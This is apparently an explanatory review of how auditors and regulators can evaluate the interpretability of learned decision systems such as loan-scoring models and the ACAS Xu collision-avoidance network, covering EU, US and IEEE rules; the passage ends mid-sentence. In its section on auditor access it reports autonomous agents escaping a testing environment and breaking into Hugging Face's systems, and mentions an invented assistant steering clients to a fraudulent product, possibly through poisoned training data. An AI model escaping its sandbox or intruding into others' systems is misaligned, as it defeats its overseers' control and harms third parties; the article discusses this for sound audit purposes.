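# Evaluating Interpretability of Learned Decision Systems for Auditors and Regulators

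## What it means for a decision system to be interpretable to an auditor

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how a system reaches its decisions well enough for a stated purpose. Learned decision systems are hard to interpret because their rule for turning inputs into decisions is learned from data or experience, so there is no programmer-written rule to look up. A bank validator, an aviation certifier, a public audit office or an accident investigator may have to judge such a system without having built it. Here, "auditor" means any such outsider who must reach a defensible conclusion about the system.

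### Two learned decision systems

A loan-scoring model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. The lender refuses the loan if this probability passes a threshold. Fitting the model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates match the outcomes of past loans as closely as possible. If there are a dozen weights, one per fact, an examiner can read them and see how each fact affects the estimate. A deep neural network passes the inputs through several layers of simple arithmetic units and may have millions of weights, hardly any of which correspond to something a credit officer would recognise.

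Each loan decision stands more or less alone. Other systems act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation that the next one has to deal with. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain it through ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, the system on large aircraft that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The parts are these:

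- A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. For ACAS Xu, the version for drones, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until loss of vertical separation, and the previous advisory.
- An action, a, is one of the moves open to the system. ACAS Xu has five for horizontal conflicts: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.
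- Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. They depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to.
- A reward, r, scores each transition. In collision avoidance a near miss carries a large cost, an advisory a small one, and reversing an earlier advisory a further cost.
- A policy, π, maps each state to an action, a = π(s). The best policy earns the highest expected total of rewards over time.

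One way to find that policy is to compute a score Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The score is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The policy then picks the action with the highest score, π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a). The designers of ACAS X compute the scores by working backwards from the moment of a potential collision and store them in a table that the aircraft consults once a second.

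The ACAS Xu table is too big for an aircraft's flight computer. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put a heavily thinned version of the table at more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how engineers addressed this by training a deep neural network to approximate the table. The network takes in the state and outputs a score for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the highest score. This is a deep neural network policy, meaning a policy π computed by a network. Engineers often write it π_θ, where θ stands for all the weights.

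Most network policies are trained by reinforcement learning rather than derived from a table. The system tries actions, and training makes those that earned reward more likely. A language model acting as an agent can also be described as a policy, where the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next piece of text or tool call. Regulators have started to plan for reinforcement learning. In June 2026, the European Union's aviation safety agency extended its draft AI guidance to cover it (EASA, 2026).

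### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". This definition has remained in common use, but it doesn't specify which human, or what that person should be able to do with the explanation. A statistician may understand equations that mean nothing to a judge. And someone who knows why a lender refused one application may not know how its model treats applicants in general. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, make a similar distinction between a regulator, who may care about behaviour over the whole range of inputs, and a layperson, who may care about one prediction in their own case.

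*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people to whom a system might be interpretable into roles. In its loan example, the creators are the lender or the software firm that built the model. The operators are the staff who enter the applicant's details, and the executors are the senior employees who decide what follows from the score. The applicant is the decision-subject, and past borrowers whose records were used to train the model are data-subjects. The staff of the financial regulator and the ombudsman are examiners, which is also an auditor's role.

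The people involved with a lending model want different things from an explanation. Creators want to improve the model. Operators want to know whether they gave it the right inputs. The applicant wants to know what to change in order to get the loan, and the lender may be reluctant to answer, since an applicant who understands the model well can game it. The examiner needs something different from all of them. A sentence such as "your debts are too high relative to your income" might help the applicant but give the examiner no basis for judging the system, because it describes only one case and comes from the lender being examined.

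Tomsett and colleagues distinguish an explanation, the information a system provides about a decision or about its own general behaviour, from an interpretation, the understanding a person gains from that information. On this account, interpretability depends on the reader as much as on the model, so nobody can certify a system as "interpretable" without saying who the reader is. EASA (2026), in a paper addressed to other aviation authorities, takes a compatible view and asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context.

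### What an auditor has to be able to do

Auditors need interpretability for four tasks: predicting what the system will do in untested cases, finding out whether it acts on a forbidden reason, tracing the cause of a failure, and defending their findings to others.

Auditors need to predict a system's behaviour because approval always covers more cases than the tests did. An examiner may have seen the loan model's output for ten thousand applicants and still be accountable for its decisions on the next million. Prediction is harder for policies, because one unexpected action leads to states that the examiner never considered. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, a guidance page from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, calls knowing enough to predict and prevent future harm "prospective understanding".

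A forbidden reason is a fact, such as an applicant's ethnicity, that the system must not act on even if doing so improves its results. Withholding that fact from the model does not guarantee that it has no influence, because a postcode may carry much of the same information. Comparing outputs across groups can reveal a gap, but the gap alone does not show what caused it. An auditor may also need to declare that the system uses no forbidden reasons, which is harder than finding one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

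Tracing a failure means working back from a harmful outcome to its causes. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues trace part of the failure to the TCAS logic, which was designed on the assumption that pilots comply and did not reverse the other aircraft's advisory when one crew did not. Engineers could find that assumption in written rules and change it, but a trained network has no such rule. Tomsett and colleagues add that an investigator who wants to replay a decision needs the system as it was when it made that decision, which is difficult to arrange if the policy keeps learning.

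An auditor's findings must also withstand challenge by others, whether in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*). Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, writes that "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." Agreement is necessary but probably not sufficient, because two auditors who rely on the same misleading explanation will agree and both be wrong.

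All four tasks depend on what the auditor can access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) names a separate category, outside-the-box access, for training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Usage varies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the training data as part of white-box access, and they use "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of actions but not the weights. A statement that an auditor "had white-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the developer provided.

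Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case. An AI assistant at a financial advice firm begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can check whether someone poisoned its training data, and the advice firm can go through its logs and stored documents. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to guess at the cause by probing the assistant, and reaches a weaker conclusion.

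*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties examining the most advanced models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

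### Why testing may not settle the matter

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that it is sometimes enough to test a system thoroughly and count its failures instead of understanding it. They argue for interpretability when the people who set the problem could not write down everything they wanted, a condition they call incompleteness.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because it can't be quantified. A radar operator who is unsure where a missile is can put a number on that doubt and reason with it. But nobody can list every scenario in which a self-driving car might fail. For a loan model, "fair" may be too abstract to encode, and the designers may have protected some groups while overlooking a bias that affects another. A clinical system may be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment.

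The argument is that a test compares behaviour with a written criterion, so if the criterion omits something important, a system can pass every test and still be unacceptable. A person who sees the system's reasons may recognise a bad one without having thought to prohibit it beforehand. An explanation can therefore expose a gap in the specification that the tests don't cover.

Whether an explanation helps an auditor depends mostly on whether people notice bad reasons when they see them and whether the explanation matches what drives the output. Neither is safe to assume. Brundage and colleagues warn that interpretability without rigour could produce unjustified trust by giving clear but misleading accounts of systems that cannot be clearly explained. An auditor misled this way is worse off than one who knows they have only test results.

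Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves make a respectable case that many systems need no explanation, such as ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They write that explanation is unnecessary where mistakes have no significant consequences, or where people have studied the problem so well and validated the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance can only belong to the second group, because its mistakes have serious consequences.

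The work of Christensen and colleagues supports this more strongly than an appeal to experience would. They treat the score table as the complete specification of what the network should do. Because no finite sample of tests can certify a network over a very large space of inputs, they run the network on every point of the table's grid. Wherever it picks the wrong advisory, they store the right one in a small lookup table that overrides the network. For their simplified horizontal system, this means checking 40 networks at 53,792 points each, a little over two million checks. The combined system then gives the correct advisory at every grid point, without anyone having to understand the networks' weights.

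This is a narrow counterexample to the idea that auditors must always look inside the system. The guarantee covers the grid points but not the continuous space between them, and the full-scale tables are up to four orders of magnitude larger. The method also needs a complete table to check against, which a loan model or a policy learned by reinforcement learning doesn't have.

Here, "correct" means "agrees with the table", which people built from assumptions. In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X cut collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS, yet issued 38% more advisories when aircraft approached parallel runways. The designers had not modelled such approaches explicitly. Testing exposed the gap, but only because someone had thought to include parallel runways.

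The same paper also shows what looking at a policy can add. It maps a much simplified version of the collision-avoidance policy, with relative altitude on one axis and time to potential collision on the other. People who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised that the policy delayed its alert when the intruder was at almost the same altitude. The delay turned out to be sound, since waiting a moment shows which aircraft will end up higher and avoids an order that the system would have to reverse. The map also showed no alert in the last five seconds, because the policy was based on the assumption that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. A simulation built on the same assumption would not have revealed a problem, but an examiner who learns the reason can object that some pilots react faster.

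The exemption for collision avoidance seems right for the step from table to network, but much less convincing for the step from what people want to the table.

### Neither disclosure nor accuracy

Transparency, as Tomsett and colleagues use the word, is the level to which a system provides information about its internal workings, its structure and its training data. It is a matter of disclosure. A developer can publish every weight of a network and leave an auditor no wiser about what the network will do next. (Ward uses "transparent" differently, for a model simple enough to understand, so the word needs checking wherever it appears in an audit report.)

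Even a decision system written by people can be hard for an auditor to interpret fully. Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand, and anyone with the specification can read it line by line, but Kochenderfer (2010) reports that it contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". A reader can follow what these rules do without being able to find out why they are there.

Auditability is broader than interpretability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies the term to the characteristics, processes and design features of a system that make auditing possible. These include good logs and version records, which help an investigator a great deal even when the model itself is unreadable.

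Accuracy measures how often a model's output is right, but a model can score well for reasons an auditor would have to reject. An average also hides where the errors are. The better networks in Christensen and colleagues' study matched the table on at least 97% of inputs, but that should not reassure an auditor if the rest include an advisory to turn towards the other aircraft. A short, readable rule can also be a bad one. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose asking people to predict a model's output and scoring their predictions against what the model does, whether or not it is right, so someone who can foresee the model's mistakes has understood it.

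## What laws and supervisors ask to be shown

Few rules for learned decision systems contain a test of interpretability. Lawmakers have created duties to make a system "transparent", to explain a decision or to check that a model is sound, but have mostly left others to work out what counts as compliance. To apply such a duty, an evaluator has to turn it into a test that a system could fail.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

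The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III. These purposes include scoring people's creditworthiness, so the Act covers the loan model described earlier. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the "provider", and the organisation that uses it, such as a bank, is the "deployer".

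Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as amended, requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. For a lender, this means that staff can say what a score means and when they should not rely on it. An evaluator could test this by giving staff real cases and comparing their answers with the provider's test results. For example, the evaluator could ask whether a score of 0.2 means that one in five such applicants defaults, and whether that holds for groups the training data barely covered. Article 13 doesn't set a pass mark for such a test. It doesn't clearly require an explanation tool either, since the provider has to describe the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable".

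Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system in use to "correctly interpret" its output, to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and to override or stop it. The word "correctly" implies that an interpretation can be wrong, so an evaluator can test for errors. A suitable experiment would mix wrong outputs with right ones and count how often overseers reject each kind. An overseer who rejected everything would catch every error, so the evaluator needs both counts. Nobody can review each action of a policy that acts every second, so the evaluator would instead test whether the overseer notices that a run of actions is going wrong in time to stop it.

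Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation a provider must draw up, comes closest to what an auditor needs. Point 2 covers the system's "general logic", the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the system's objective, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also document its tests, including those for possible discriminatory impacts, and the responsible people must date and sign the test reports.

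For a loan model with a dozen weights, a provider could explain the logic in a page, and an auditor could check the explanation against the weights. For a deep network, it is hard to know what would satisfy the requirement. If "parameters" means weights, no one could state the relevance of more than a few. If it means inputs such as income, the obvious answer is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. The auditor then has to find out whether those scores match how the network produces its outputs. Researchers have also tried to link Annex IV statements to circuits, which are small parts of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour.

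Annex IV requires providers to report the metrics they used to measure compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. A provider that has measured how well deployers interpret the output must therefore disclose the metric it used, but it can choose an easy one.

The duty to state assumptions may prove more valuable than the duty to describe the logic. For example, it would reveal that the collision-avoidance policy assumes a five-second pilot response, and an examiner can object to that assumption without understanding any network.

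### When these duties start, and for which systems

None of these three duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the regulated product they belong to. One of the main reasons lawmakers gave was the delay in technical standards, which are also the most likely source of a pass mark.

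Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are largely exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. It is unclear whether retraining a loan model on another year's data would count as a significant design change, so some of the models that most need examining could stay outside the Act for years.

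Many control policies fall under other rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in its marked-up text that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in certain sectors with their own safety law. These products include drones and, since July 2026, machinery. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, and must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. An auditor of a drone's collision-avoidance network will therefore work from aviation rules, and Articles 13 and 14 will matter only indirectly.

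The most important provision for language models is the AI Office's power to investigate. The Office, a Commission body, supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Under Regulation 2026/1744, it can order operators to give access to these systems and explain them, appoint independent auditors, and fine a company that answers a request with incorrect or misleading information. These powers go well beyond those the outside investigators had after the Hugging Face break-in. But to prove that an explanation is misleading, the Office would need evidence of what drives the model's output, and the power to demand an explanation doesn't provide that evidence.

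### What a refused applicant can demand

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a bank may have to explain a model it bought from someone else. Systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, are exempt.

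*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Evaluators could test this by planting an error in an applicant's file, such as a repaid debt listed as outstanding, and checking whether people who receive the explanation find the error.

Article 86 has applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation did not postpone it, because the regulation deferred only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), also reads the deferral as limited to Chapter III.

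The right, however, covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the deferred part of Chapter III. A lender could plausibly argue that no system has that status until December 2027. An applicant could plausibly reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already names credit scoring. The lender could also cite the exemption for older systems, which applies to almost the whole Act.

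Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as data protection law does for fully automated decisions. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had reached its assessment.

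The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

An evaluator who can query the model can check an explanation of that kind directly. If the company tells the customer that a higher income would have changed the outcome, the evaluator raises the income, keeps the other inputs the same and runs the model again. The standard set by the word "actually" is harder to check, because several changes might each reverse a refusal and the company can choose which one to mention. A statement about income can be true even if the customer's postcode lowered the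 score more.

The ruling also shows that an adequate explanation depends on who is reading it. A formula is not a useful explanation for a phone customer, but an auditor might want one to check whether the stated reasons follow from the model.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access to information where disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court ruled that national law cannot decide in advance whether to refuse access. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. An official can then compare what the company told the customer with the protected material, though the Court did not prescribe a method for doing so.

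Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

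The commentary goes further than the European rules by describing acceptable ways to select the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The lender may instead compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. In a model that adds up points, either method is simple arithmetic, but they can give different answers. Suppose an applicant earns 20 points for debts and 15 for payment history:

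| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| Payment history | 15 | 27 | 12 | 40 | 25 |

Debts are the main reason for the refusal under the first method, and payment history is the main reason under the second. Both answers comply with the commentary, so two auditors who can read the whole model could still disagree about the main reason.

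In a deep network the inputs interact, so no factor has a fixed number of points, and the lender needs a separate method to estimate each factor's contribution. In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. It added that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations, produced by a separate method after training, must be able to validate them, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

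The 2026 changes to Regulation B do not appear to alter this duty. The November 2025 proposal behind them dealt instead with lending practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. But the changes may make reasons more important, because if a gap in outcomes can no longer support a case under the Act, an examiner has to establish whether the lender used a forbidden factor or a stand-in for one.

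### What a bank should know about its own model

Bank supervisors also want banks to understand the models they rely on. In April 2026 three US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, SR 26-2. The new guidance includes a review of "conceptual soundness", which covers a model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. The agencies accept that examining the underlying theory may not be practical for every model, and they offer "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as alternatives.

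Laws and supervisors don't specify any measure of interpretability, or how good a result has to be. A bank could test its chosen measure by training a version of its loan model with a known flaw, such as heavy reliance on postcode, and checking whether the measure leads a validator to the flaw. If the measure produces equally reassuring charts for the sound and flawed models, the bank can't use it to judge whether a model is sound.

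The guidance is not enforceable. A bank that departs from it faces no supervisory criticism for that alone, though the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that also withdrew its older handbook on the subject. The handbook had been more explicit about explainability, with a step that has no equivalent in SR 26-2. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), it called for a decision on whether the explainability of a hard-to-evaluate model was appropriate for its use.

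The new guidance excludes "generative AI" and "agentic AI" as novel and rapidly evolving, but the agencies define neither term. The principles apply to other AI models, so they cover a network that scores loan applications but not a language model that writes to customers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to adjust customers' credit limits every month is much harder to classify. It acts repeatedly without waiting for instructions, which sounds agentic, but in size and method it may resemble a scoring model far more than a chatbot.

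The definition of "model" adds to the doubt because it covers methods that produce "quantitative estimates". A network that computes a score Q(s, a) for each possible credit limit produces estimates, but one trained to output the limit directly arguably does not, even if both would always choose the same limit. The OCC announced that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, which may lead to clearer boundaries.

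### How much opacity supervisors might accept

In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that many of the guidelines did not mention explainability but implied it through duties to document a model's logic or challenge its assumptions.

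The strictest rule the paper describes concerns models bought from outside. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats such a model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it, whereas Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to rest on the best available information. The difference affects many firms. In a 2024 British survey that the paper cites, half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. To use the Emirati rule as a pass mark, a supervisor would still have to decide how to establish that a firm fully understands a model.

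Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several weaknesses of current explanation methods. An explanation may not match the model's actual decision, may change drastically after a small change in the input, and may not hold for a wider population. A misleading explanation can also look plausible. They also note that there is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete. This seems the most serious problem for a supervisor, because measuring inaccuracy requires something to compare the explanation with, while anyone can measure instability by rerunning the method on slightly altered inputs.

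They add that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent", with a threshold that depends on the context and the assessor. This is realistic, but it makes agreement between auditors harder, because two supervisors with different thresholds could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

The paper nevertheless suggests that supervisors could let banks use some models that fall short of explainability standards. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and its explainability gap would have to be limited. The bank would compensate with safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and automatic mechanisms that halt the model in extreme conditions. The paper argues that a ban would deprive banks of better ways to manage risk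 and leave customers with worse decisions.

A floor on a model's results can limit the damage from its errors even if nobody understands the model. Banks use some models to calculate risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they must hold. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's total may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models. At 85%, for example, the bank would have to use €85 billion, so an error in the model could do less damage. The floor protects the bank's solvency, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

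The proposed waiver is harder to defend. A supervisor who must confirm that the explainability gap is "limited" needs to measure it, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves report that no accepted metric exists. The performance comparison doesn't solve this problem, since the complex model may be more accurate because it relies on a forbidden reason. The comparison would at least expose cases where the bank gives up interpretability without gaining performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a Canadian report for the view that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones, and they suggest that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one.

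### A standard with levels

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to setting a pass mark. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 (none) up to 5, separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. An assessor can find each level's requirement met or unmet. At level 3 for users, for example, the system must be able to explain its most recent action on request, and at level 4 it must be able to say what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

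The separate scales keep a good result for one group from hiding a bad one for another. A delivery robot might answer its owner's questions fluently but keep no records that would help investigate a collision. The standard does not specify which level a system needs, so a regulator or buyer has to choose one.

Its main weakness for an auditor is that checking whether a robot answers "why did you do that?" is much easier than checking whether the answer is true. IEEE's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, but the developer of a learned policy may sincerely believe an explanation that is wrong.

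| Duty | Who must meet it | Question an evaluation could answer | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Can the deployer's staff say what an output means and when not to rely on it? | None; "sufficiently transparent" |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Do overseers reject wrong outputs, keep right ones and step in soon enough? | None; "as appropriate and proportionate" |
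| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2 | Provider | Does the model follow the logic that the documents describe? | None; a list of required contents |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Can the affected person use the explanation to find an error and contest the decision? | None; "clear and meaningful" |
| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22 | Company responsible for the automated decision | Does the explanation describe what the company actually did with the person's data, and would the stated change alter the result? | None, but a complex formula alone fails |
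| Regulation B, reasons for refusing credit | Lender | Are the stated reasons the factors that counted most against the applicant? | Partial; the commentary accepts certain methods and rules out generic reasons |
| SR 26-2, conceptual soundness | Bank | Does the interpretability measure expose a flaw in the model's design? | None; not enforceable |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Anyone who adopts the standard | Which level does the system reach for certifiers, and which for investigators? | One for each level, but no required level |

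## How interpretability and its evaluation have been classified

Laws do not specify which property makes a system "transparent" or an explanation "meaningful". Researchers have distinguished several properties that could qualify. A system can have one without the others, so an auditor's verdict depends on which ones the audit tests.

### Lipton's categories

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which draws further information out of a model after training. Transparency here means that people understand the mechanism, whereas Tomsett and colleagues use the word for disclosure. Lipton describes three forms of it:

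- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a single solution.

The loan model with a dozen weights does well on all three. An examiner can work out a score with a calculator in minutes. Each weight describes how strongly one fact is associated with default. A second examiner who refits the model to the same data should get the same weights.

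Decomposability is the least reliable of these. Lipton points out that a linear model may link flu vaccination to either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Similarly, the weight on an applicant's number of open accounts could change sign if the lender adds another input. An examiner who reads that weight in isolation can misjudge it, even though all the arithmetic is visible.

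Every entry in the score table for collision avoidance has a plain meaning, and the designers understand the calculation that produced it. Finding one advisory takes little more than a lookup, but nobody can take in the whole table. Lipton suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work needed for a single output. The table has only the second. To reproduce one advisory from the network that replaces the table on board, an examiner would need thousands of multiplications, and the intermediate results would mean nothing to them.

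Lipton developed these categories mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and they do not cover what happens after a policy acts. Someone who can work out the advisory for the present state must still predict how the pilots will respond and where both aircraft will be a few seconds later.

Lipton says that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree, and rejects the common generalization that trees are interpretable and networks opaque. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the inputs, and each branch ends in an output. A tree with 20 levels can have more than a million end points. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has only 11 numbers, and an examiner could check all of them in a few minutes. But any single decision in the tree takes at most 20 tests, each in plain words, while the network's hidden units may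 not correspond to anything the examiner could name.

Some later classifications leave out this point. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three forms as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable, but the compact network is a counterexample. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) labels whole types of model, classing decision trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable. An auditor needs to know the size of the fitted model as well as its type.

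### Local, global and post hoc explanations

A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global explanation accounts for the system's general behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need local explanations to justify a particular refusal and global ones to detect bias. Mittelstadt adds in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a person can understand only fairly simple models as a whole, but may understand parts of a larger one, such as a single weight or branch.

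Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, use "local" and "post hoc" as synonyms. They are better kept apart, because all four combinations exist:

| | Loan decisions | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Global, readable by design | The full list of weights | A short rule list that covers every situation |
| Local, readable by design | One applicant's points for each factor | The rules behind one advisory |
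| Global, post hoc | A small tree trained to imitate a scoring network | A map of a network's advisories by distance and time |
| Local, post hoc | A feature attribution for one refusal | A score for each sensor reading's contribution to one advisory |

Even many local explanations do not amount to a global one. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may make a saliency map look very different, so an examiner can't assume that an explanation for one applicant holds for the next.

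Lipton also describes a post hoc method for explaining a game-playing policy. One model chooses the actions, and a second turns the first one's internal state into sentences about strategy. The second model is trained to produce sentences that resemble what human players said about their own play, so its explanations may be fluent and plausible without describing why the policy acted. Lipton compares this danger to college admissions, where officials' appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have disguised discrimination.

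### Should high-stakes models be readable by design?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones. Rudin's best-known claim is that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", where an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the simpler model matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original; otherwise, it misdescribes the original in some cases. For example, a simpler model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%.

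That argument is weaker than it seems, because a partial account can still be true, such as the statement that an extra €5,000 of income would have reversed a refusal. An auditor who can query both models can also find where their outputs differ. The more serious problem is that a stand-in model can match the original's outputs but reach them in a different way.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. The linear model could therefore rely on race even if COMPAS did not, so agreement between their scores doesn't show whether COMPAS depends on race.

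Rudin also disputes the claim that readable models are less accurate for data with meaningful columns, such as credit records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and correcting the data produced larger gains. For data from Broward County in Florida, Rudin reports that three rules do about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

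The algorithm that found these rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

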